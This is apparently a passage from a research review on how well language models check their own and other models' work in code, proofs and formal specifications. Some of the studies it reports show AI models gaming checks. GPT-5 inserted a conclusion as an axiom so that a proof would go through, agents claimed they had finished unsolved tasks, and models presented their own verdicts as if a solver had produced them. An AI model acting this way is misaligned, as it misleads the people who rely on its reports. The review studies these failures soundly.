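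Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more when another model from the same family checked them, and most when a model from a different family did. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking themselves. Compared with weaker solvers, they accepted more wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

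Post-training had a similar effect. It raised the average accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models by 8.2% and that of the Qwen3 models by 35.4%. It also made both families accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from self-checking, though they gained more from checking other families' answers.

Checking helped more on mathematics, SAT and Sudoku than on knowledge questions, where a checker needs the same facts as a solver. It also helped less on matrix products, because checking a small product takes about as much work as computing it.

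### Why did self-checking gain so little?

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work as they go, which leaves little for a separate check to add. They searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek outputs, but in only 1% to 2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The older models gained more from self-checking.

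The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A single "wait" anywhere in an output counted as self-checking, whether or not the model checked anything. The four families also differ in many other ways. A better test would prevent a reasoning model from checking its work while answering, then measure whether a separate check produced a larger gain.

Differences in the generators' accuracy probably explain part of the result. The checker in the first section's worked example added 27 points to a generator with 40% accuracy, but would add only 6 to one with 90%. When a strong model checks the work of models from other families, many of them are weaker than it is, so there is more to gain. Lu and colleagues averaged over all the generators in each group instead of matching them for accuracy, so their result shows that strong models are useful checkers of other models' work,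 but it is weaker evidence about which checker is best for a given strong generator.

The extra false acceptances might also occur because a strong model makes most of its errors on hard problems, where any checker would probably miss more of them.

Lu and colleagues have more direct evidence that similarity itself is harmful. They measured how similar the text of the two models' solutions was for 132 pairs of different models. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the checker accepted, both within and across model families. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose.

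The models are more closely related than their family labels suggest. The four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger reasoning model R1. For a Qwen3 checker, 11 of the 15 generators from "other families" are also Qwen models by origin. A checker completely unrelated to the generator might do better than these results suggest.

### Does a model favor its own mistakes?

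A model could accept its own errors because it is biased toward its own writing, or because it would make the same error again when checking. Changing the style of an answer might solve the first problem but not the second.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, investigated the first possibility. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles and then compare their own summaries with those by the other models and by people. The models tended to favor their own. GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were trained to recognize their own text, their preference for it rose as they got better at recognizing it. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 even preferred the summary labelled as their own when the labels were false.

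However, swapping the order of the two summaries reversed 25% of GPT-4's choices and 89% of Llama 2's. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over both orders, but a judge this inconsistent will often choose its own inferior text by chance.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reproduced this study and three others with a control for such uncertainty. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as the judge favoring itself.

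On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On news summaries, the effect reversed, with GPT-4 about 20 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. Self-preference remained on some other tasks after the control. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B had a 65% chance of voting for its own wrong answer, 23 points higher than for another model's wrong answer. On a set of programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B favored its own failing programs by 10 points, though this figure comes from only 45 examples.

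*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every model judge tested on medical answers ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges did. The judges favored answers from models in their own family by about the same amount. Hiding who wrote the answers made almost no difference, which suggests that anonymity doesn't solve the problem. But the outside judges were also models, so the comparison can't show which ranking was right.

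Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested the second possibility, that a model repeats its errors. Their study used questions about medical images, not formal outputs. Six small open models answered questions from five datasets. Each model then judged the wrong answers of all six, in a fresh session and without knowing which model had written them. Testing all 36 combinations let Jin and colleagues separate effects that most studies mix, because they could account for checkers that accept more answers regardless of which model wrote them and for generators that make more convincing errors.

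After these adjustments, all six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. For example, a checker that accepts 60% of comparable errors from other models would accept about 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 93% at 8.53.

When the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier answer, they made the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79% of cases. This can therefore happen without the models recognizing their own writing. Reading an image a second time is much the same task as reading it the first time, whereas checking a plan or a SAT assignment is easier than finding one. The effect may therefore be smaller for formal outputs.

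Asking the same model a more specific question also helped. In a method called MirageCheck, the model first answers the question again from scratch. If the new answer differs from the old one, the model identifies a visible detail that would decide between them. It looks for that detail in the image without seeing either answer, then compares what it found with both. Averaged over the five datasets, the false acceptance rate was 40%, compared with 73% for an ordinary self-check. In a five-round correction loop, ordinary self-checking lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%, while MirageCheck prevented the loss but produced no real gain, ending at 41.3%.

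### Frontier models grading mathematics

The models in these studies are small or old. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger ones on recent Olympiad and university competition problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions in numbered steps. Fifty-two annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, marked all 1,860 steps. A step that relied on an earlier error counted as wrong. Only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout.

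Pandit and colleagues had 29 models mark the same steps. The table shows what would happen if a system accepted a solution only when the checker approved every step. The counts are calculated from the published rates, and the last column shows the verifier gain over the 21% of solutions that were initially correct.

| Checker | Correct solutions accepted (of 42) | Wrong solutions accepted (of 158) | Accepted solutions that are correct (%) | Gain (points) |
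|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 10 | 78 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 15 | 69 | 48 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 37 | 32 | 54 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 65 | 39 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41 | 126 | 25 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41 | 132 | 24 | 3 |

The checkers differ much more in the errors they miss than in the correct solutions they reject. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B approved nearly every solution, so using them as checkers had almost no benefit. A checker can also reject a wrong solution for the wrong reason. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the wrong solutions, but when asked for the first faulty step, it identified the right one in only 63% of them.

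The three models that wrote the solutions also graded their own and each other's. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two. It may have a blind spot for its own errors, or those errors may have been harder to find, since GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions. GPT-5 caught its own errors more reliably than Gemini's. Claude Sonnet 4 approved most steps regardless of which model wrote them, and it had trouble finding errors in the stronger models' solutions. GPT-5 was therefore a better grader of its own solutions than Claude was.

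Pandit and colleagues also report that on most problems, each model judged more of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving, but that standard is low. A checker that approved every step would match the solving score, since it would be right about every correct step and wrong about the rest, and one that also caught a few errors would exceed it.

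The smaller open model gpt-oss-20B improved from 59.7 to 70.9 on a balanced score when it reasoned for longer on each check. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 short checks barely changed its score, as one would expect if short checks tend to miss the same errors.

### Different companies, the same wrong answers

If different models also share blind spots, replacing the checker helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. For 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

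Random choice is a lenient comparison, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well as models. The differences between pairs of models are still informative. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 points more often than comparable models from different companies. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13 points more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company and a shared base design together added 14 points, while the same increase in accuracy added 5. Choosing a checker from another company may therefore help, but the benefit varies widely, and two highly accurate models may share more errors than their origins suggest.

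Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for grading the others. This raised the scores of models weaker than the judge, because the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades, using questions with known answers.

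*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for judges that read written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate when the questions were in multiple-choice form and the right answers were known, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

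To measure how alike two models are, Goel and colleagues compared their actual agreement, A, with the agreement E that two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

(A − E) / (1 − E).

A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The measure accounts for accuracy because two accurate models often agree simply by being right. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 other models and found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the accuracy of the models being judged. The effect tended to be weaker for larger judges. But models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable, which makes an independent checker harder to find.

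*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

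These findings apply only partly to formal outputs. A program or plan can be wrong in many ways, so two models will rarely write the same wrong one. But a checker can still accept the generator's error, even if it would not have made that error itself. A checker should therefore be judged by how often it accepts that generator's wrong outputs, which agreement on multiple-choice questions predicts only roughly.

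### Pairing reviewers

A developer may use both the same model and a different one as reviewers. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared combinations of reviews on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code modules, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. One review by Claude in a fresh session plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude.

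The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between the models, because the pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and weaker outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing in a fresh session and scored slightly below Claude reviewing in the original conversation. Together with Claude Sonnet 4's results on mathematics, this suggests that a weak outside model is a poor substitute for a capable model checking its own work.

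The study has a single author, and the records of the Claude reviews lack the raw outputs. Song excluded one Claude run because he could not confirm that its records were unedited. Because the errors were planted and not Claude's own, the main reason to expect it to do badly didn't apply. The experiment therefore can't show how much a different reviewer helps with errors a generator makes itself. Even with planted errors, the mixed pair missed 43% of them.

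## Does running the code supply the missing check?

An interpreter runs a program correctly even if its author misunderstood something, whereas two models can share the same misunderstanding. But a run only shows what the program outputs. Whether that output is right depends on a test or a specification (a formal statement of what the program must do), which the model that wrote the program may also have written. Code therefore falls between Blocksworld plans, which VAL can check against rules that an expert wrote, and essays, which no program can check.

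Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, and means the second-largest distinct value. A model takes the request to mean the second number from the top after sorting, and writes a program and two tests:

```
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]

assert second_largest([4, 9, 7]) == 7
assert second_largest([9, 9, 7]) == 9
```

Both tests pass. The first would pass under either reading. The second passes because the model misread the request in the same way when it wrote the program and the expected value, which should have been 7. The run shows only that the program and the tests agree. If the model had read the request correctly when it wrote the tests, the second test would have failed, but the failure would not have shown whether the program or the test was wrong.

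### Repair with tests that came with the task

Early research on code repair avoided this problem by using tests from outside the model. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala et al., 2023) studied Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 tasks from APPS, a harder collection of Python problems. The model wrote one or more programs, and the system ran them on the task's full test suite. If none passed, the model received the error message or a failing input for each program, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a repair.

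Repairs require extra model calls, so Olausson and colleagues compared drafts plus repairs with an equal number of fresh programs. For GPT-4 on APPS, ten first drafts with one repair each had 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 fresh programs. Two first drafts with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh programs. Adding first drafts helped more than adding repairs, probably because it raised the chance that one draft was nearly right.

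The weak point was the models' explanations of why their programs failed. When GPT-4 explained the failures of GPT-3.5's programs, repair did better than both fresh sampling and GPT-3.5's self-repair at every budget. Sixteen programmers also explained 40 failing programs that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4's repairs succeeded 52.6% of the time with the programmers' explanations and 33.3% with its own. Of the 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers'. These models are old, but the experiment shows that an accurate failure report is not enough for a model to work out what to change.

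### Tests by the author of the bug

When the model also writes the tests, even the failure report may be wrong. A correct program will fail a test that has the wrong expected value, and the model may then break the program while trying to fix it. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that repeated debugging raised scores substantially with the benchmarks' own tests, but with tests the models had written, some scores fell below those of the first attempt.

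*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) examines the opposite error, in which a faulty program passes a test. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote programs for tasks from three benchmarks, then wrote tests for programs that gave wrong outputs. A test counted as detecting the fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct reference program passed it.

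Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults. When the model wrote the tests after the faulty code, in the same conversation, they detected about 14%. Starting a new conversation did not help if the prompt still contained the code. Detection was then 9 to 18 percentage points lower than with the description alone, depending on the model. Adding the description to a prompt that contained the code raised detection by only about two points, so the models evidently took the expected values mostly from the code. Asking them to reason step by step or to verify their tests did not eliminate the drop in detection.

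The 4,374 tests that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from the description alone detected more faults than the 7,789 it wrote when asked to verify its work, so the number of tests doesn't explain the difference. Line coverage doesn't explain it either. The description-only tests ran more than 95% of the program lines for every model and still missed about three quarters of the faults. That share is higher than it would be for ordinary bugs, because Konstantinou and colleagues excluded programs that failed more than half of the reference tests and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task.

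Some test-writing tools discard tests that fail on the current program. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) notes that this can remove the tests that expose the program's defects. A coding agent's decision that it has finished is also weak evidence that it has solved the task. In data that Jarmak reports in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one model submitted work in every trial, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

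### Search code with known answers

Tests are more useful when they contain information that the generator did not supply. In the Thought of Search method, a model writes two Python functions for a class of puzzles. One lists the states that a single move can reach, and the other recognizes a goal. An ordinary search program then uses them to solve any puzzle of that class. The move function is sound if it lists only states that a legal move can reach, and complete if it lists all of them. Originally, an expert read the code and told the model what to fix. In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues (2026) replaced the expert's comments with automatic tests.

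The first tests run the goal function on known states. In the Game of 24, for example, a list containing only 24 is a goal, but a list containing 24 and 1 is not, because a number is left over. Next, the system runs a search on a few puzzles to look for soundness errors. An optional partial soundness test rejects obviously illegal moves. Each move in the Game of 24 combines two numbers into one, so the list must become exactly one number shorter. Finally, completeness tests check that the function that generates moves finds certain known ones. After a failure, the system gives the model the example that caused it, and the model rewrites the failing function.

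Cao and colleagues tested five models on five kinds of problem, with five runs each. When all the tests were used, every run that passed them produced code that solved all the Game of 24 puzzles. On average, a model needed 2 to 10 calls for each kind of problem, and no further calls to solve the individual puzzles.

When the experiment was repeated without the partial soundness test, the results changed most in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The table gives the average percentage of Sokoban puzzles solved by the first version of the code and by the version that passed all the tests in use.

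| Model | First code, without partial test | Final code, without partial test | First code, with partial test | Final code, with partial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 20 | 20 | 56 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 76 | 76 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58 | 95 | 36 | 73 |

The partial test cannot affect the first code, so the differences between the two "first code" columns are due to chance. That makes the results for the last three models hard to interpret, but the first two clearly improved from 0%. Llama 3.1 70B's code checked for walls but not for other boxes, so the player could push one box onto another's square. It passed all the other tests but solved nothing. The partial test, which requires the player and every box to be on different squares, catches this fault the first time it occurs.

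The partial test for Blocksworld could miss a different fault. Three models left out the rule that the hand must be empty before it lifts a block off another, so if the hand was already holding a block, that block vanished from the state. The test compares the number of clear blocks with the number on the table. Losing the held block changes neither number, so only the other tests could have found this fault. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that passing every test guarantees nothing, and they checked every solution separately, using VAL for Blocksworld and Sokoban.

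### A new program for every problem

People can write these tests once for thousands of puzzles with the same rules. But each scheduling request has its own constraints, so the model must write a new program each time, usually without prepared tests. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with asking the model for the answer directly. It tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 100 problems each in calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and logic puzzles. The programs were either general Python or code for Z3, a solver that finds values satisfying stated constraints. If a program crashed or found no solution, the model could revise it up to five times.

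Direct answers did better in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and task. (The paper's more detailed counts add up to 16.) Revision removed most crashes but could not help when a program ran normally and returned a wrong plan. Amonkar and colleagues examined a sample of 80 failures by hand and found that most came from a wrongly stated constraint, such as a start time entered as an end time. Z3 reports no error in these cases because it correctly solves the constraints it is given.

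DeepSeek-R1 sometimes worked out an answer in its reasoning and then wrote a program that only printed it, so running the program did not check the answer. A program that states the problem's constraints still has an advantage over a direct answer, even if it is right less often, because a person can compare the constraints with the request.

### Proofs about every input

The checkers for Dafny, Verus and Lean can establish that a program has a property for every permitted input, not only those in a test suite. *AlgoVeri* (2026) divides such a verified program into a specification, an implementation and a proof. The specification usually consists of preconditions on the inputs and postconditions on the outputs. Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) leave most of the proving to an automatic solver, which may need hints in the code. In Lean, the author builds the proof from explicit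 steps.

The proof is only as informative as the specification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, describe a faulty function for finding the largest number in a list. A simplified version in Dafny is:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For the list 5, 3, 7, this program returns 0. Dafny accepts it because the postcondition after "ensures" requires only a result of at least zero. With the same postcondition, Dafny would reject a correct program, since the largest number in a list may be negative. A specification can therefore be both too weak and too strict. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives a similar example written by a model and notes that the verifier also accepts the postcondition "true", which every program satisfies.

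Vempaty and colleagues measured how often this matters by running Claude Opus 4.7 in an existing system that writes Dafny code and translates it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition at all. For these, Dafny had checked basic properties, such as that the program terminates, but not that it returns the right answer. The example in the system's prompt had no postcondition either, which probably explains most of the omissions. The evidence that the programs were mostly good came from HumanEval's basic tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed, rather than from Dafny's approval.

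Their own system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests, so the figures do not measure wrong specifications alone.

### Specifications that copy the bug

A model that reads a faulty program before writing its specification may describe the fault as intended behavior, as happens when models write tests. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a written requirement and a C program, without saying whether the program was correct. People originally wrote all the programs, of which 500 were correct and 903 were wrong. The models wrote specifications, and the verifier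 Frama-C tried to prove that each program satisfied its specification.

The first two numeric columns show how often the proof succeeded. The third gives the result of the acceptance formula from the first section for an even mix of correct and wrong programs. The last two group the accepted wrong programs by the apparent fault in the specification.

| Model | Correct programs accepted (%) | Wrong programs accepted (%) | Accepted programs that are correct (%) | Specification copied the bug | Specification too weak |
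|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6 | 9.2 | 61 | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.6 | 7.6 | 67 | 36 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2 | 3.7 | 87 | 27 | 6 |

Most proof attempts failed even when the program was correct, so the low false acceptance rates are less reassuring than they look. With GPT-5.4-mini, a successful proof barely distinguished correct programs from wrong ones. GPT-5.5 did much better, but most of its false acceptances came from specifications that described what the program did instead of what it was required to do. For each model, only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a faithful specification. An automatic procedure assigned these labels, which agreed only moderately with human judgement. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may understate what the models can do.

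Feedback from the verifier had mixed effects. GPT-5.5 used a two-stage method, first working out the intended behavior from the requirement alone. Adding rounds of revision raised the number of correct programs it could verify from 110 to 166, but the number of faithful specifications for wrong programs fell slightly, from 256 to 251. A failed proof means that the program and specification disagree, so if the program is wrong, changing the specification to make the proof succeed hides the bug.

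### When the proof is no longer the hard part

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave models 581 problem statements from the competition site Codeforces, without programs, and had them write a specification for each. They turned each specification into code that could accept or reject concrete inputs and outputs. Many of the test cases came from "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%.

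GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had included only cases that a specification should accept. About a fifth of its specifications handled all the valid cases but also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output. When it judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 wrong ones.

Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, it solved 153 correctly in Python, so misunderstanding the problem was not the main cause of the wrong specifications. Trying to prove that a correct program meets its specification can expose a specification that is too strict, because the proof fails, but not one that is too weak, because the proof succeeds.

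People miss weak specifications as well. While building *VeriContest*, a benchmark of 1,006 Rust programming problems, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) found 60 incomplete postconditions in specifications that experts had already reviewed. They found them by testing the specifications against deliberately wrong outputs. One problem is to find the first and last positions of a number in a list, or return −1 twice if the number is absent. Its postcondition accepted the positions −9 and −8.

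On this benchmark, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems, an adequate specification for 57.2% and an accepted proof for only 13.8%. Proof has since become much easier. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems then in the benchmark, in about 35 hours and at a median cost of $1.20 each. The conditions were easier than in the original test because the model worked in Lean and could revise its proofs, although 71% passed the first official check. The model also started from specifications that experts had reviewed. The study did not test whether it could write them, so it is unclear how far newer models have closed the gap between writing code and writing specifications.

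Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that tools should make it easy for users to judge whether a specification is correct. *DafnyCert* (2026) suggests one way. It calls a specification weak if two programs satisfy it but return different outputs for the same valid input. This definition also covers specifications that deliberately allow several answers. Suppose a specification for finding the second-largest number allows duplicates to be counted either separately or once. For the list 9, 9, 7, one program could return 9 and another 7, and the user could choose between them without reading any Dafny. But if the user wanted 7 and the specification required 9, every program that satisfied it would return 9, so there would be no disagreement to show the user.

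## Who checks that a formal statement means what was intended?

A user who can't read Dafny can still compare the outputs of two programs, but theorem statements rarely allow such an easy test. Lean's kernel, which is about as reliable as any checker in use, checks whether the proof establishes the statement, not whether the statement means what was intended.

### What the kernel certifies

When the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, the definitions and any axioms the proof uses. This holds no matter who wrote the proof or how long it is, so nobody has to read the proof to trust its steps. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's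 staff, finished the work in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

Somebody has to read a formal statement to check that it means what was intended. The classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that every finite simple group (a building block of finite groups) belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states it in Lean without proofs. The statement takes a few lines, but it depends on the definitions of all the groups in it. Van Doorn defined most of the sporadic groups by presentations, which are lists of generating elements and the equations they satisfy.

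As with program specifications, a finished proof rules out some faults in these definitions but not others. If a wrong equation turned one sporadic group into a different group, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But if the definition of an infinite family were loose enough to include every finite simple group, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless.

A reviewer also has to check the axioms behind a theorem, which Lean can list. Van Doorn's file declares an axiom called "omitted", which lets any proposition count as proved. The axiom was openly a placeholder for missing proofs, but the kernel accepts a theorem that depends on it just as it accepts any other.

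The kernel also checks a statement without using the meanings its names suggest. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, point out that a formula about cubes and tetrahedra is logically unchanged if its predicates are renamed P1 and P2. They conclude that a formula is faithful only relative to a statement of what its symbols mean. Their example is "Every student passed some exam". One formula treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam, another uses a single property, "passed some exam", and a third includes grades. All three are defensible, but the second cannot express which exam a student passed, so whether it is adequate depends on what the formula is for.

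### How often accepted statements are wrong

Audits find many formal statements that compile but don't mean what was intended. A statement compiles if Lean can parse it and its types fit together. *ProofNet* is a collection of undergraduate mathematics problems, each with an expert-curated Lean version. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) gathered 3,752 attempts by models to formalize such problems, and human annotators judged only 1,142 (30%) equivalent to the English.

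The experts' own versions also have faults. *Ground False* (An, Min and colleagues, 2026) audited them, and *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) reports that the audit found 163 of 367 (44%) faithful. Another 75 are stronger than the source, 55 are weaker, and 64 differ from it without being either. For the remaining ten, the English was ambiguous or wrong.

Some of these faults are more harmful than others. A proof of a stronger statement also establishes the original, though the stronger statement may be false and so impossible to prove, while a proof of a weaker one establishes only part of the original. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a weaker version of an exercise from a linear algebra textbook. Early in the book, F is defined as either the real or the complex numbers. The exercise relies on this convention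 without repeating it, and the ProofNet version covers only the complex case.

Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but compilation still overstates how well they do. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) counts a statement as faithful only if it compiles and two judges from different model families approve it. On a random sample, this rule agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of cases and erred mostly by rejecting faithful statements. A further review examined statements that compiled but failed the rule. For six of the seven systems that wrote a statement in a single attempt, 78% to 100% of these statements contained real translation errors.

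Zhang and colleagues also tested an agent that could use Lean's error messages. The messages accounted for most of its gain in compilation, but nearly half of that gain consisted of statements that compiled without meeting the faithfulness rule.

Even the labels in such collections need checking. Mei and Douglas took 351 statements from the *Beyond Compilation* release. A GPT-5.2 judge had scored 245 of them highly enough to count as correct, but experts who reviewed the ones flagged by Mei and Douglas's checks found defects in 61 of the 245. In 43 of the 61, the fault was in the original English, not the translation. The true number of defective statements may be higher than 61, because the experts reviewed only flagged items. In 621 pairs from six research projects, they found 205 defects. Some may be deliberate, since a project may prove a more convenient version of a theorem than the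 one its text describes.

### When one model writes the statement and the proof

A wrong formal statement usually makes a proof harder or impossible. Occasionally it makes one easier, and a model that writes both the statement and the proof can benefit from that. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*. They count an error as gaming if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not have allowed, regardless of the model's intent.

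The test used 303 logic problems, 203 from a collection called FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. In each, the task is to decide whether a conclusion follows from premises given in English. The model had to invent its own vocabulary, turn the premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, and then prove the theorem, its negation or neither. Each condition ran three times.

When models did all this in one pass, Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. The models left 27% to 43% of the problems undecided, and 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right. In other runs, the prompt told them which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, but they still mostly reported failure when that answer was wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, examined 124 wrong answers that came with valid proofs and found the formalization faithful in 95. Of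 the other 29, 17 came from runs with the hint and 12 from the two conditions without it combined.

The results were different when one call wrote the axioms and the theorem, and a second call had to prove the theorem without altering them. GPT-5 added axioms of its own in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the judge classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts failed. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, but it made errors earlier, in the translation.

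One FOLIO problem shows both patterns. A premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion says that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. Connecting them requires a rule that a country that wins the most medals at an event's location wins the most at the event. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, could not complete the proof, and inserted the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the last Olympics, identical to the conclusion, after noting in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial. It correctly answered "true".

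A program can catch GPT-5's added axiom by comparing the file before and after the proof. DeepSeek-R1's file did not change, so its error can be found only by comparing the axioms with the English, and Claude missed it when it tried. Claude also missed a case in which "a design by Max" was translated as a design that Max adores. The finding that gaming is rare therefore covers only what these methods could detect. The search focused mostly on wrong answers and conflicting proofs, but an unfaithful translation can yield the right answer, as in the Tokyo case.

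Contracts give a model more opportunity to add assumptions, because lawyers leave so much unstated. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) used strict logic to relabel 400 examples from a set of real non-disclosure agreements, in which annotators had marked whether a clause supports a claim. Added variants brought the total to 610. The most common change, in 71 cases, was from "supported" to "neutral", because the inference needed an assumption that the clause did not contain. Two trained annotators agreed on 81% of the labels and disagreed mainly about whether an inference needed such an assumption.

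Five models then translated the clauses and claims into logic, and the solver Z3 worked out what followed. In one example, the clause requires only that a party return materials on request, but the model's translation added axioms about permissions and about duties that outlast the agreement. A solver treats added axioms like these the same way as those taken from the contract. The prompt partly invited these additions by asking the models to write out the assumptions that a legal context implies.

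The same models also had to classify each claim as the solver would. They sometimes gave a definite verdict as though it came from the formal logic when the solver's actual result was neutral, which Wang and colleagues call scope laundering. The rate ranged from 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when cases where its code was invalid are excluded. The models' own verdicts matched the human labels more often than the solver's did, by 8.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so scope laundering looks like an improvement on a leaderboard. But those verdicts don't have the solver's guarantee, and a reader who sees them beside the formulas could easily assume they do.

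### A round trip through English

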